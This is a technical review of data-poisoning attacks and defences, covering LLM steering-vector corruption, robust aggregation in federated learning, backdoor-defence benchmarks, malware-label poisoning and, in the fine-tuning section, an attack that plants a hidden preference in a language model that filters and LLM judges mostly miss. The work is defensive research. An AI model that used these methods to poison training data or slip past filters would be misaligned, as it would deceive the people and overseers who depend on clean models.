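*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) judges an estimate of the mean by its effect on a task, so it doesn't need the true mean. The study tested steering, a technique for changing how a language model behaves. Steering averages the model's internal activations over answers that show some behaviour, such as seeking power, and separately over answers that don't. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, which the user adds to the model's activations to encourage the behaviour. The researchers corrupted up to 40% of 800 training pairs and measured how strongly the vector changed the model's preference between answers.

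Some errors in the mean matter less for this task than their size suggests. If a share s of the pairs have their labels swapped, each average moves towards the other, and the difference between them becomes

(1 − 2s) × the original difference.

Swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector by 40% but on average doesn't change its direction, so a user could correct for it by scaling the vector up. Steering mostly withstood corruption of up to 10–20% of the pairs. Replacing genuine pairs with examples of another behaviour did more harm, because it changed the vector's direction and could introduce the second behaviour.

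The ranking of the estimators changed again. The Lee–Valiant method was the most consistent. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers, whereas it had tended to remove too much from the word embeddings. The alternatives to Lee–Valiant included median of means, and most of them gave almost the same result as the ordinary mean. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to activations that are far from normally distributed and have more dimensions than there are examples.

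Lee–Valiant worked well when the injected behaviour pointed in roughly the opposite direction to the intended one, but it was unreliable when the two were similar. When examples of power-seeking corrupted the data for wealth-seeking, it treated genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did. When some of the tests were repeated with 8,068 training pairs, the results varied less from run to run, but Lee–Valiant still removed only part of the corruption's effect.

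## Trimmed averaging in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners, such as phone users, banks or hospitals. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and begins the next round. Google uses this method to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

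The server never sees the training data, so it can't sanitise them and can only inspect the updates that clients send. A malicious client can train on false data (data poisoning) or make up its update (model poisoning). Model poisoning is the greater danger under a plain average, because a single client can move the model anywhere by sending large enough numbers.

### Replacing the average

The server can instead combine the clients' updates with a robust rule, such as taking the trimmed mean or median of their values for each parameter.

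Krum compares whole updates. If the server expects at most c malicious clients out of m, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − c − 2 nearest updates. It then uses the update with the smallest total and ignores the others. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the smallest totals.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved error rates for the trimmed mean and the median. ("Byzantine" is a computing term for participants who may send anything at all.) If each of m clients has s examples and a share ε of the clients is malicious, the error with the trimmed mean is of order

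ε/√s + 1/√(ms),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary sampling error for all the data together. The first is the damage that malicious clients can do. It shrinks as s grows, because honest clients with more data agree more closely and leave an attacker less room to hide. For 60,000 images spread over 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the terms are 0.0082 and 0.0041. The median has an additional term of order 1/s but needs weaker assumptions.

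No method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors, but the constants may be large. The rate also depends on how the updates are distributed. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that if the updates are assumed only to have bounded covariance, the error of both coordinate-wise rules can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. This factor is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. Tian, Zhang and colleagues add in *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks* that guarantees for robust averaging assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is seldom true of phones or hospitals.

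### Attacks fitted to the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tested these rules against an attacker who knows which one the server uses and tries to push the model in the opposite direction to honest training in every round. All 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, took part in every round. The server knew the number of malicious clients and trimmed 20 values from each end. TRIM had a similar advantage in 2018.

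The four datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), tissue images from patients with bowel cancer (CH-MNIST) and breast-cancer records. To make the clients' data differ, the researchers divided the clients into as many groups as there were classes, then gave half of each class to one group and spread the rest over the others. The breast-cancer data has only two classes, so each group received half of each class. That dataset also has only 455 training records, fewer than five per client.

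The table shows test errors for neural networks. The attacker sees only the data and updates of the clients he controls.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Trimmed mean, before and after attack | Median, before and after | Krum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4% | 6%, 14% | 6%, 28% | 11%, 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 10%, 26% | 9%, 21% | 16%, 90% |
| CH-MNIST | 9% | 17%, 69% | 17%, 57% | 29%, 73% |
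| Breast cancer | 1% | 2%, 14% | 3%, 17% | 3%, 17% |

Krum did worst on the three image datasets, probably because it relies on a single client's update in each round. An attacker who could see every honest update usually did more damage than one who could not. For example, such an attacker raised the trimmed mean's error on MNIST to 23%.

These are serious failures, but the trimmed mean was still much better than no defence. In a smaller test with logistic regression on 6,000 digits, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the plain average's error from 10% to 54%. The trimmed mean's error rose from 12% to 27%, so it prevented 61% of the damage. This probably understates the trimmed mean's benefit, since an attack designed for the plain average could have harmed it more.

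The trimmed mean can fail even when it removes every malicious value. Suppose all 20 malicious clients send values for one parameter that are higher than any honest value. Trimming 20 values from each end removes all of them, but it also removes the lowest 20 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the average of the remaining 60 is 0.42 standard deviations too high. This can happen to every parameter in every round. With 1% malicious clients and trimming to match, the shift would be 0.03 standard deviations, and with 0.1% it would be 0.003.

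In the experiments, the attacks became effective once more than about 10–15% of the clients were malicious. Data poisoning usually did much less harm. Flipping labels on the malicious clients raised the trimmed mean's error by at most three percentage points on three datasets, but from 17% to 37% on the tissue images. A more elaborate data-poisoning attack on the 6,000 digits took ten days to compute and raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 13%.

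Fang and colleagues also adapted TRIM to this setting. Their version discards the updates that most increase the loss on 100 validation images held by the server. With logistic regression on MNIST, it reduced the trimmed mean's error under attack from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. But when the attacker had designed the updates for Krum instead, the filter raised the trimmed mean's error from 15% to 18%. Krum's error under that attack was still 58% with the filter, compared with 72% without it.

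### Smaller shares of malicious clients

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that we can learn little about systems in commercial use from tests like these. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for an attacker who can only tamper with clients' data. Their limit for an attacker who sends false updates is 0.01%, because he has to break into each phone's software and stay undetected. They based these limits on published surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of compromised phones.

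The researchers used three datasets and gave each client a different, randomly drawn mix of classes:

- **FEMNIST:** handwritten letters and digits, 34,000 clients, 50 of them selected in each round
- **CIFAR-10:** small photographs, 1,000 clients, 25 per round
- **Purchase:** shopping records in 100 classes, 5,000 clients, 25 per round

One study tested the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and norm bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit and then takes a plain average. With the shares of malicious clients considered realistic in the study, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point under any of these rules. Even with 1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than five points.

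Norm bounding also requires much less computation. Production systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round. With that many clients, Multi-Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while norm bounding only has to measure the length of each update.

The case for the plain average is weaker. With 0.01% of clients sending false updates, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. For FEMNIST, the researchers report a loss of ten points in their introduction but about two in their results. They call the plain average highly robust, yet describe a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service. By that standard, the losses on Purchase matter, and a defence with little overhead is worthwhile.

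### Why the two studies disagree

| | Fang and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 in most tests | 1,000 to 34,000 |
| Clients taking part in each round | All, in most tests | 25 or 50 |
| Malicious clients | 20% in most tests | 0.01% or 0.1%, with higher shares for comparison |
| Can the attacker add fake clients? | Yes | No |
| Accuracy reported | Final model, in most tests | Best model from any round |

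The number of malicious updates explains much more of the difference than the strength of the attacks does. In the earlier study by Fang and colleagues, 20 malicious clients took part in each of 2,000 rounds, so the server received 40,000 malicious updates. On FEMNIST, with 0.01% malicious clients, 50 clients per round and 500 rounds, it would receive an average of 2.5. Weaker attacks do not explain the difference, because Shejwalkar and colleagues included the attack by Fang and colleagues and developed stronger ones.

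The two studies agree better when their shares of malicious clients are similar. At 10% malicious clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that robust rules performed worse than the theory behind them suggests, and the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST.

A small share of malicious clients also makes light trimming possible. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, about 95% of rounds contain no malicious client, and only about one in 840 contains two or more. A server could therefore trim one or two values from each end and lose little honest data. In the experiments, however, the trimmed mean cut exactly as many values from each end as there were malicious clients in the round, a number that no real server would know.

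Reporting the best model from any round favours the plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a single false update can stop a model trained with the plain average from learning anything further. If that happens in round 400 of 500, the best accuracy from the first 399 rounds still counts, although the final model may be useless. An operator could keep the earlier model, but would need reliable test data to identify it. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, where the attack ran in every round, choosing the best model helped less, lowering the trimmed mean's error on MNIST from 14% to 12%.

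The assumption about fake clients matters most for smaller systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so an attacker would have to spend $2.5 million on phones alone to control 0.01% of Gboard's installations. In a project with 1,000 volunteers and no checks on who joins, an attacker could add 200 phones for $5,000 and make up 17% of the clients, which is enough for the attacks in the earlier study to work.

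A group of 50 hospitals is different again, since one hospital is already 2% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates impractical here, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained computers. They tested only false data in this setting, and it did no harm even with the plain average. Neither study tested whether an intruder could stay inside one hospital's system long enough to poison the model.

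*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) lends some support to the 2022 version of the argument. It tested attacks on images, text and tables under practical conditions and found that idealised tests often overstate the risk. It also recommends measuring how stable an attack's effect is over time, since success in the final round alone can be misleading.

### Honest clients who look like attackers

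A client with unusual data sends an unusual update. Suppose that nobody is attacking the model, and that 10 of 100 phone users write in a dialect. Their updates raise one parameter by 1, while everyone else's leave it unchanged. The plain average raises it by 0.1. A trimmed mean that drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values removes all ten dialect users' values, so the parameter doesn't change. The median also leaves it unchanged. If this happens in every round, the model never learns the dialect.

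Krum has a related problem, because it selects an update close to many others. It therefore seldom selects an unusual client's update, and even a typical client's update reflects only that client's data. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 without an attack, with about 50 images per client. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the plain average, 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 84.2% for the median.

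The trimmed mean also reached 86.6%, but if it cut as many values as there were malicious clients, as the researchers describe, it cut none in this test and was identical to the plain average. Fang and colleagues' results give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by trimming, because their server still trimmed 20 values from each end when there was no attack. The trimmed mean's error was one or two percentage points above the plain average's on three datasets and eight points above it on the tissue images. They also found that errors generally rose as the clients' data became more different, with or without an attack.

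A trimmed mean can fail to protect a model if it trims too few values. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), the trimmed mean's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.4% without an attack, one point below the plain average. When malicious clients flipped their labels, its accuracy fell to 33.2%, hardly better than the plain average's 31.8%. Random noise reduced both to below 14%. These results would be expected if malicious clients outnumbered the values trimmed from each end.

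Average accuracy cannot show which clients lose accuracy because of trimming. A drop of one percentage point could mean slightly worse predictions for every client, or a drop of ten points for a tenth of them. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to report accuracy separately for clients with unusual data.

An attacker can also exploit differences between honest clients by having the clients he controls copy one of them, which gives that client's data too much weight. The copied update is genuine, so a filter can't detect the attack from the update's contents. In the benchmark described next, this attack lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 65.5%.

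### The trimmed mean in a common benchmark

In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Clients either sent an update after each training step or trained for longer before sending one. The data was either divided evenly or split so that each client had a skewed mix of classes. This made 2,040 combinations.

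The table shows selected averages over the attacks, training methods and data splits. The model-poisoning attacks here aim to reduce overall accuracy. The data-poisoning group consists of targeted and backdoor attacks, some of which also manipulate the updates.

| Rule | MNIST accuracy, model poisoning | CIFAR-10 accuracy, model poisoning | MNIST attack success rate, data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
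| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |

The trimmed mean ranks 14th of 18 rules (including the plain average) against model poisoning on MNIST, and 11th of the 17 rules with results on CIFAR-10. It ranks 13th of 18 against the data-poisoning attacks on MNIST. DnC, which applies spectral filtering to the updates, ranks second against model poisoning on both datasets.

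Norm bounding defended against model poisoning better than the trimmed mean on both datasets, which agrees with what Shejwalkar and colleagues say about simple defences. But norm bounding hardly reduced the success of the targeted and backdoor attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on general accuracy, so their reassuring results do not extend to backdoors.

Krum ranked near the bottom against model poisoning but stopped most of the targeted and backdoor attacks. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) reports a similar pattern for systems that learn to order search results. There, Krum and Multi-Krum generally defended against data poisoning better than the trimmed mean and the median, except on a smaller dataset.

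On MNIST, the trimmed mean fell behind the plain average only when the data was skewed. Under model poisoning, its average accuracy with evenly divided data was 73.9%, compared with 73.2% for the plain average. With skewed data, it was 44.3%, compared with 51.8%. The trimmed mean may have done worse because it trimmed honest but unusual updates, although it beat the plain average on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of split.

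Only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80% under model poisoning when the data were skewed. It gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as an update the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. Tian and colleagues, however, consider it infeasible for the server to build a suitable validation set, because the server cannot see the clients' data.

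## Filters for neural-network training data

An organisation that collects its own photographs, programs or text can check every example before training, whereas a federated server has no access to its clients' data. Researchers have proposed many defences for neural networks trained on such collections, mostly against targeted and backdoor attacks. Some rank examples by loss or distance, as TRIM and the sphere filter do, and only results for these defences are evidence about that kind of trimming. Others have a language model read or rewrite the examples, or leave the data unchanged and repair the network after training.

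### How tests of backdoor defences differ

Almost all of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed come from nine leading security and AI conferences held between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a network after training, 33% during training and less than 5% before it. The last group excludes at least one data filter, Spectral Signatures, which they count as a defence during training.

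Most papers used three datasets, one to three kinds of network and one to five attacks. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which both contain very small images, and only about 20% of papers used ImageNet. The most common poison shares were 1% and 5%, while 5% of papers tried a share of 0.5% and 10% of papers tried a share of 20%. If a defence looks good in one paper and poor in another, different test conditions may be the reason.

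Abad and colleagues therefore ran 15 defences under the same conditions on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their more than 3,000 experiments covered four network designs, five attacks, unpoisoned data and poison shares of up to 20%. The table shows some of their averages for CIFAR-100. For comparison, undefended networks averaged about 80% accuracy on unpoisoned data, and attacks on them succeeded about 74% of the time.

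| Defence | What it does | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 20% poison | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Removes images far out along the main direction of variation | 41.4% | 95.3% | 69.1% | 46.5% |
| Compatibility clustering | Removes groups of images that don't help the network learn the others | 55.9% | 95.1% | 69.2% | 63.9% |
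| Metasift | Searches for a clean subset | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| NAD | Fine-tunes the trained network on clean images | 32.0% | 25.0% | 68.3% | 62.1% |
| PDB | Plants a second, harmless backdoor to override the attacker's | 34.3% | 20.7% | 71.6% | 60.5% |

Spectral Signatures is the closest of these to the filters for linear models. It applies spectral filtering within each class, using the network's internal representations of the images. At a poison share of 20%, the attacks almost always succeeded against it. It also lowered accuracy by about 11 points when there was no poison. NAD and PDB did much better at 20%, but they change the network or its training, so their results are not evidence about trimming.

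### When poison is most of a class

The number of classes helps to explain why Spectral Signatures did so badly. In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker takes images from all classes, adds the trigger and gives them all the same label. With C equally large classes and a poison share of ε, the poisoned proportion of the images carrying that label is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)/C).

If all the poison is in one class, a 1% share of CIFAR-100 puts 500 poisoned images alongside about 500 clean ones. A filter that looks for outliers within that class then has no clean majority to compare them with. MNIST has only ten classes, so the same 1% makes up about 9% of the class.

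| Dataset | Poison share | Poisoned proportion of the chosen class | Attack success after Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 50% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 84% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 96% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 83% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 91% | 84.6% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 98% | 97.7% |

Attack success rises with the calculated proportion, but this doesn't prove that it rises because the filter loses its clean majority. Even without a defence, attacks usually work better with more poison, and Abad and colleagues report undefended rates only as averages over all poison shares. Their CIFAR-100 averages also include Narcissus, an attack that keeps the correct labels and alters only images from the chosen class. At a poison share of 1%, it has to alter every image in that class.

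### Variation between datasets

Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet. It kept attack success at or below 1.4% and accuracy at about 71%, close to the undefended level. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced accuracy to between 9% and 13%. Abad and colleagues used the default settings throughout, which may have suited ImageNet better than CIFAR-100.

Some of the attack success rates on ImageNet are meaningless because the defence had ruined the network. After NAD, accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, yet the attack success rate was 50% even with no poison in the data. A ruined network may give every image the same label, in which case its attack success rate is 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% otherwise. An average of 50% would result if half of the ruined networks gave every image the attacker's label.

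To measure how much a defence's results vary between datasets, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). They take one experiment, such as a particular attack on a particular network, and record the attack success rates A₁, …, A_D on D datasets. If Ā is the mean of these rates, the variation in that experiment is

(|A₁ − Ā| + … + |A_D − Ā|) / D.

MADS is the average of this figure over all experiments. A low score means that the attack succeeds about equally often on every dataset.

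Published success rates for the Blended attack on an undefended DenseNet-121 network illustrate the calculation. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, 49.6% on CIFAR-100 and 89.8% on ImageNet. These rates differ from their mean of 79.8% by 20.2, 30.2 and 10.0 points, so the score, which is the average difference, is 20.1. Because the rates vary this much without a defence, the variation behind a defence's score of 20 may come entirely from the attack. Comparing each defence's score with the undefended score would help to separate the defence's effect from the attack's.

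MADS also doesn't measure how high the attack success rate is, so a defence that let every attack through on every dataset would get a perfect score of 0. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had scores near zero, and none of them is usable on ImageNet. Networks there had an accuracy of 12–15% with Trap and Replace and 1–2% with I-BAU, while PDB failed to produce results.

### Easy and hard targets

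The success of a targeted attack also varies with the target. In 900 attacks on aeroplane images by Xu and colleagues, the chance of success ranged from near zero to 100%. They looked for ways to predict how hard a target would be to poison without attacking it. They argue that an image will be hard to poison if a network classifies it correctly throughout training, and easy if the network's classification keeps changing.

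Their main measure is **ergodic prediction accuracy**. They train a network on clean data M times from different random starting values, with N passes through the data each time, and check after every pass whether it classifies the target correctly. The measure is the proportion of the M × N checks that are correct. For CIFAR-10 they used M = 100 and N = 40, so an image classified correctly in 3,900 of the 4,000 checks would score 0.975.

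They then chose the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each of the ten classes and ran the Witches' Brew attack with every possible wrong label. Among the aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.8% on the low-scoring ones.

The gap may be partly an artefact, because the clean network already gives some low-scoring images the wrong label the attacker wants, so the attack seems to succeed without doing anything. Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such cases among the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label. They excluded these cases from a later analysis but don't mention excluding them from this comparison.

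Ergodic prediction accuracy also distinguishes extreme cases better than ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with the success of the Witches' Brew attack was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the measure did not predict difficulty consistently.

A defender who doesn't know a test image's correct label can use the **dominant prediction score**, the share of checks in which the networks gave their most common answer. Among the 40% of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest scores, the most common answer was correct for 98.2%.

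Neither score takes account of which wrong label the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues define the **poisoning distance**. Let w be the parameters of a clean network and g the gradient of its loss on the target image when the image carries the attacker's label. The distance is the smallest step η for which the network with parameters

w − ηg

gives the attacker's label. A fourth measure, the **poison budget lower bound**, estimates the smallest poison share that could make training settle at those altered parameters. In each of the ten classes, the researchers compared the wrong labels that were easiest and hardest for the attacker to achieve. Each of these two measures ranked them correctly in eight classes.

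### What difficulty implies for judging a defence

Xu and colleagues advise anyone evaluating an attack to report its success on the targets that are hardest to poison. They did not test any defences, but by the same reasoning, the strictest test of a defence uses the targets that are easiest to poison.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 94% of easy targets and 47% of hard ones, roughly the figures for aeroplanes. With equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 70.5%. A filter that stops every attack on the hard targets and none on the easy ones lowers the average to 47%. It stops a third of the successful attacks, but the most vulnerable images are no safer. Reporting success rates separately for the two groups would show this.

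The attack also succeeds less often when there is less poison. At a poison share of 1%, it succeeded 96% of the time for ten high-scoring pictures of dogs and 99% of the time for ten low-scoring ones. At 0.1%, the rates fell to 26% and 66%. A filter with 90% recall would reduce a 1% share to about 0.1%, so as a rough estimate, most attacks on the high-scoring dogs would fail, but about two thirds of those on the low-scoring dogs would still succeed. The filter may do worse if it misses the most harmful images.

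### Filters for language-model fine-tuning data

Companies often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of prompts with suitable answers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which a model learns a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion from answers that appear to teach it only to be brief. They tested 11 treatments of the data, including a random control, on datasets promoting Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

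The researchers set up some defences in two versions, a basic one for a defender who suspects poisoning but knows neither the method nor the target, and an oracle one for a defender who knows both. For example, the basic word-frequency filter compares the data with an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and removes examples containing words that are unusually common by comparison. The oracle version uses a clean dataset made in the same way as the poisoned one. When a language model acts as judge, it has to identify suspicious themes itself in the basic version but is given a full description of the attack in the oracle version.

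Draganov and colleagues included a control that removes examples at random, as Li and colleagues did in their tests of TraceGuard. Draganov and colleagues' control removed 10% of the examples. Random removal leaves the poisoned proportion unchanged on average, so it shows the effect of having less data. Only improvement beyond that effect counts in a filter's favour. The comparison is fairest when the filter and the control remove equal numbers of examples.

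The researchers measured attack success by asking each fine-tuned model 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing of a given kind and counting how often it named the target. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Mini, the model on which they tested every defence.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 59.8% |
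| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 62.8% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 60.8% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 54.3% |
| Judge, oracle | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50.3% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 32.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 49.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 62.8% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 57.8% |
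| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 56.5% |
| Oracle classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 31.5% |

With 50 questions and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is about seven points, not counting variation between training runs. Most differences from the control in individual columns are therefore too small to mean much. Paraphrasing nearly halved the average on this model, although Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. This result doesn't concern trimming, because paraphrasing rewrites examples without removing any.

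### Why the detection rates matter more here

The datasets in the table contained only poisoned examples, so a filter's true-positive rate (its trimming recall) is the proportion of the data it removes. Measuring its false-positive rate requires a separate clean dataset.

| Filter | True-positive rate | False-positive rate on the clean dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
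| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | – |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | – |

The basic word-frequency filter removed only slightly more of the poisoned data than of the clean data, and the basic judge removed much less. All four filters removed less data than the random control. The false-positive rates for the oracle versions come from datasets built for other attacks, so they can't show whether an oracle filter did better than chance here.

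The attack success rates alone would be weak evidence of how well these filters work. In separate experiments, Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Removing part of a fully poisoned dataset leaves the proportion at 100%, so even a filter that removed half the examples might barely reduce the attack's success.

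This matters most for Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, Activation Clustering and Isolation Forest, which resemble trimming by distance. All four look for unusual examples or groups among the embeddings. SPECTRE uses the quantum entropy scores that did well on word and image embeddings in Anderson and Phillips's tests. But any method that learns what is normal from the training set will treat poison as normal if every example is poisoned, so these results don't show how the four methods would perform when only a minority of examples are poisoned. Draganov and colleagues did not test a filter that ranks examples by training loss.

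The researchers tested a backdoor version of the attack on a half-clean dataset. The oracle judge and paraphrasing failed there too, but the researchers report no results for the distance-based filters on that dataset.

### What failure in the oracle setting shows

In the oracle setting, the judge was given the method, the target and examples, so a lack of information can't explain the filter's failure. A real defender with less information would have little reason to expect the same judge to do better.

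In the oracle setting, the judge also caught other attacks, finding every poisoned example in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler and in one about Israeli dishes. The word-frequency filter caught every poisoned example in the first dataset and none in the second. Checks like these matter because a filter that fails every test may not work at all.

Failure in the oracle setting doesn't prove the examples contain no detectable trace of the attack. Draganov and colleagues discarded every example in which the same judge model detected the target while making the datasets, which partly explains the judge's low true-positive rate. An attacker with access to that model could filter examples the same way, but a different judge might detect more.

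The oracle classifier, trained on clean examples and actual poison for all four targets, offers some evidence that the poison leaves a trace. It put examples in the correct group out of five about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and attack success for Stalin fell to zero. But a classifier this inaccurate may discard most of a dataset, and a control that removes only 10% can't show how much of the drop in attack success comes from losing data.

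Examining the trained model may reveal poisoning that a data filter misses. When researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged every model that had undergone the ordinary attack, but also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. This method worked much less well against the backdoor version of the attack.

### A test on malware detectors

Developers of malware detectors often label their training files with the verdicts of antivirus programs. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that modifies files so that antivirus programs mislabel them, while they still look almost the same to the detector as the originals. A detector trained on the modified files then misclassifies the originals. The dataset contained 241,070 Windows programs, and the attack had 60 targets, 30 malicious and 30 harmless.

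The researchers stress that the poison makes up only 0.06% of the training data per target, but for all 60 targets together it made up 3.7%. They tested six defences on eight detectors. Five of the defences removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which would have eliminated all the poison if they had ranked it as the most suspicious data.

The table gives the average attack success over the eight detectors, with labels from either Microsoft Defender alone or 13 antivirus programs combined. The averages are recalculated from each detector's results, because the published averages for the defences differ from those results by up to two points.

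| Defence | Labels from Defender | Labels from 13 programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Sphere and slab filters | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Loss-based filter | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Beatrix | 90.2% | 84.6% |
| SCAn | 94.0% | 84.8% |
| Voting ensemble (DPA) | 90.4% | 86.6% |

With labels from 13 programs, the best average result is equivalent to protecting between five and six of the 60 targets. The sphere, slab and spectral filters trim by distance, so their results are directly relevant to the filters for linear models. The loss-based filter is harder to compare with those for linear models because Yang and colleagues base it on Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags examples whose loss falls unusually fast early in training, whereas TRIM discards examples with a high loss. Beatrix and SCAn look for statistical traces of a backdoor trigger, which this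 attack does not use.

The researchers don't report the precision or recall of trimming, and the attack's success rate is a poor substitute. The test used 100 poisoned files per target. In undefended tests with labels from 13 programs, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with 50 files per target and still 56% of the time with only five. A filter could therefore catch 95% of the poison and leave more than half of the targets misclassified. The test also had no control in which files were removed at random, so part of each small improvement may come from losing 5% of the data.

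The poison consists of many slightly altered copies of the same files. Yang and colleagues suggest detecting groups of similar files and limiting how many files from each group enter the training set. This might work better than scoring files one by one, but they did not test the idea.

### How voting ensembles certify predictions

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) is a voting ensemble like the one in the earlier spam example, not a filter. It trains a separate model on each group of examples, so an inserted example can change at most one vote.

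If the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, each changed vote can reduce the lead by at most two. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same under any r inserted examples as long as

2r < a − b.

This doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, only that the poison can't change it.

Yang and colleagues used five groups. Even when all five models agree, the lead is only five votes, so the guarantee covers at most two inserted files, while the attack used 100 per target. With a random-looking assignment rule, each group would receive about 20 of the 100 poisoned files and a fifth of the clean ones. Each group would then contain about the same proportion of poison as the full dataset, so voting would offer little protection.

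A guarantee against 100 inserted files would need at least 201 groups, and the models trained on them would all have to agree. With about 169,000 training files, each model would have only about 840 to learn from and would probably make many more mistakes on ordinary programs.
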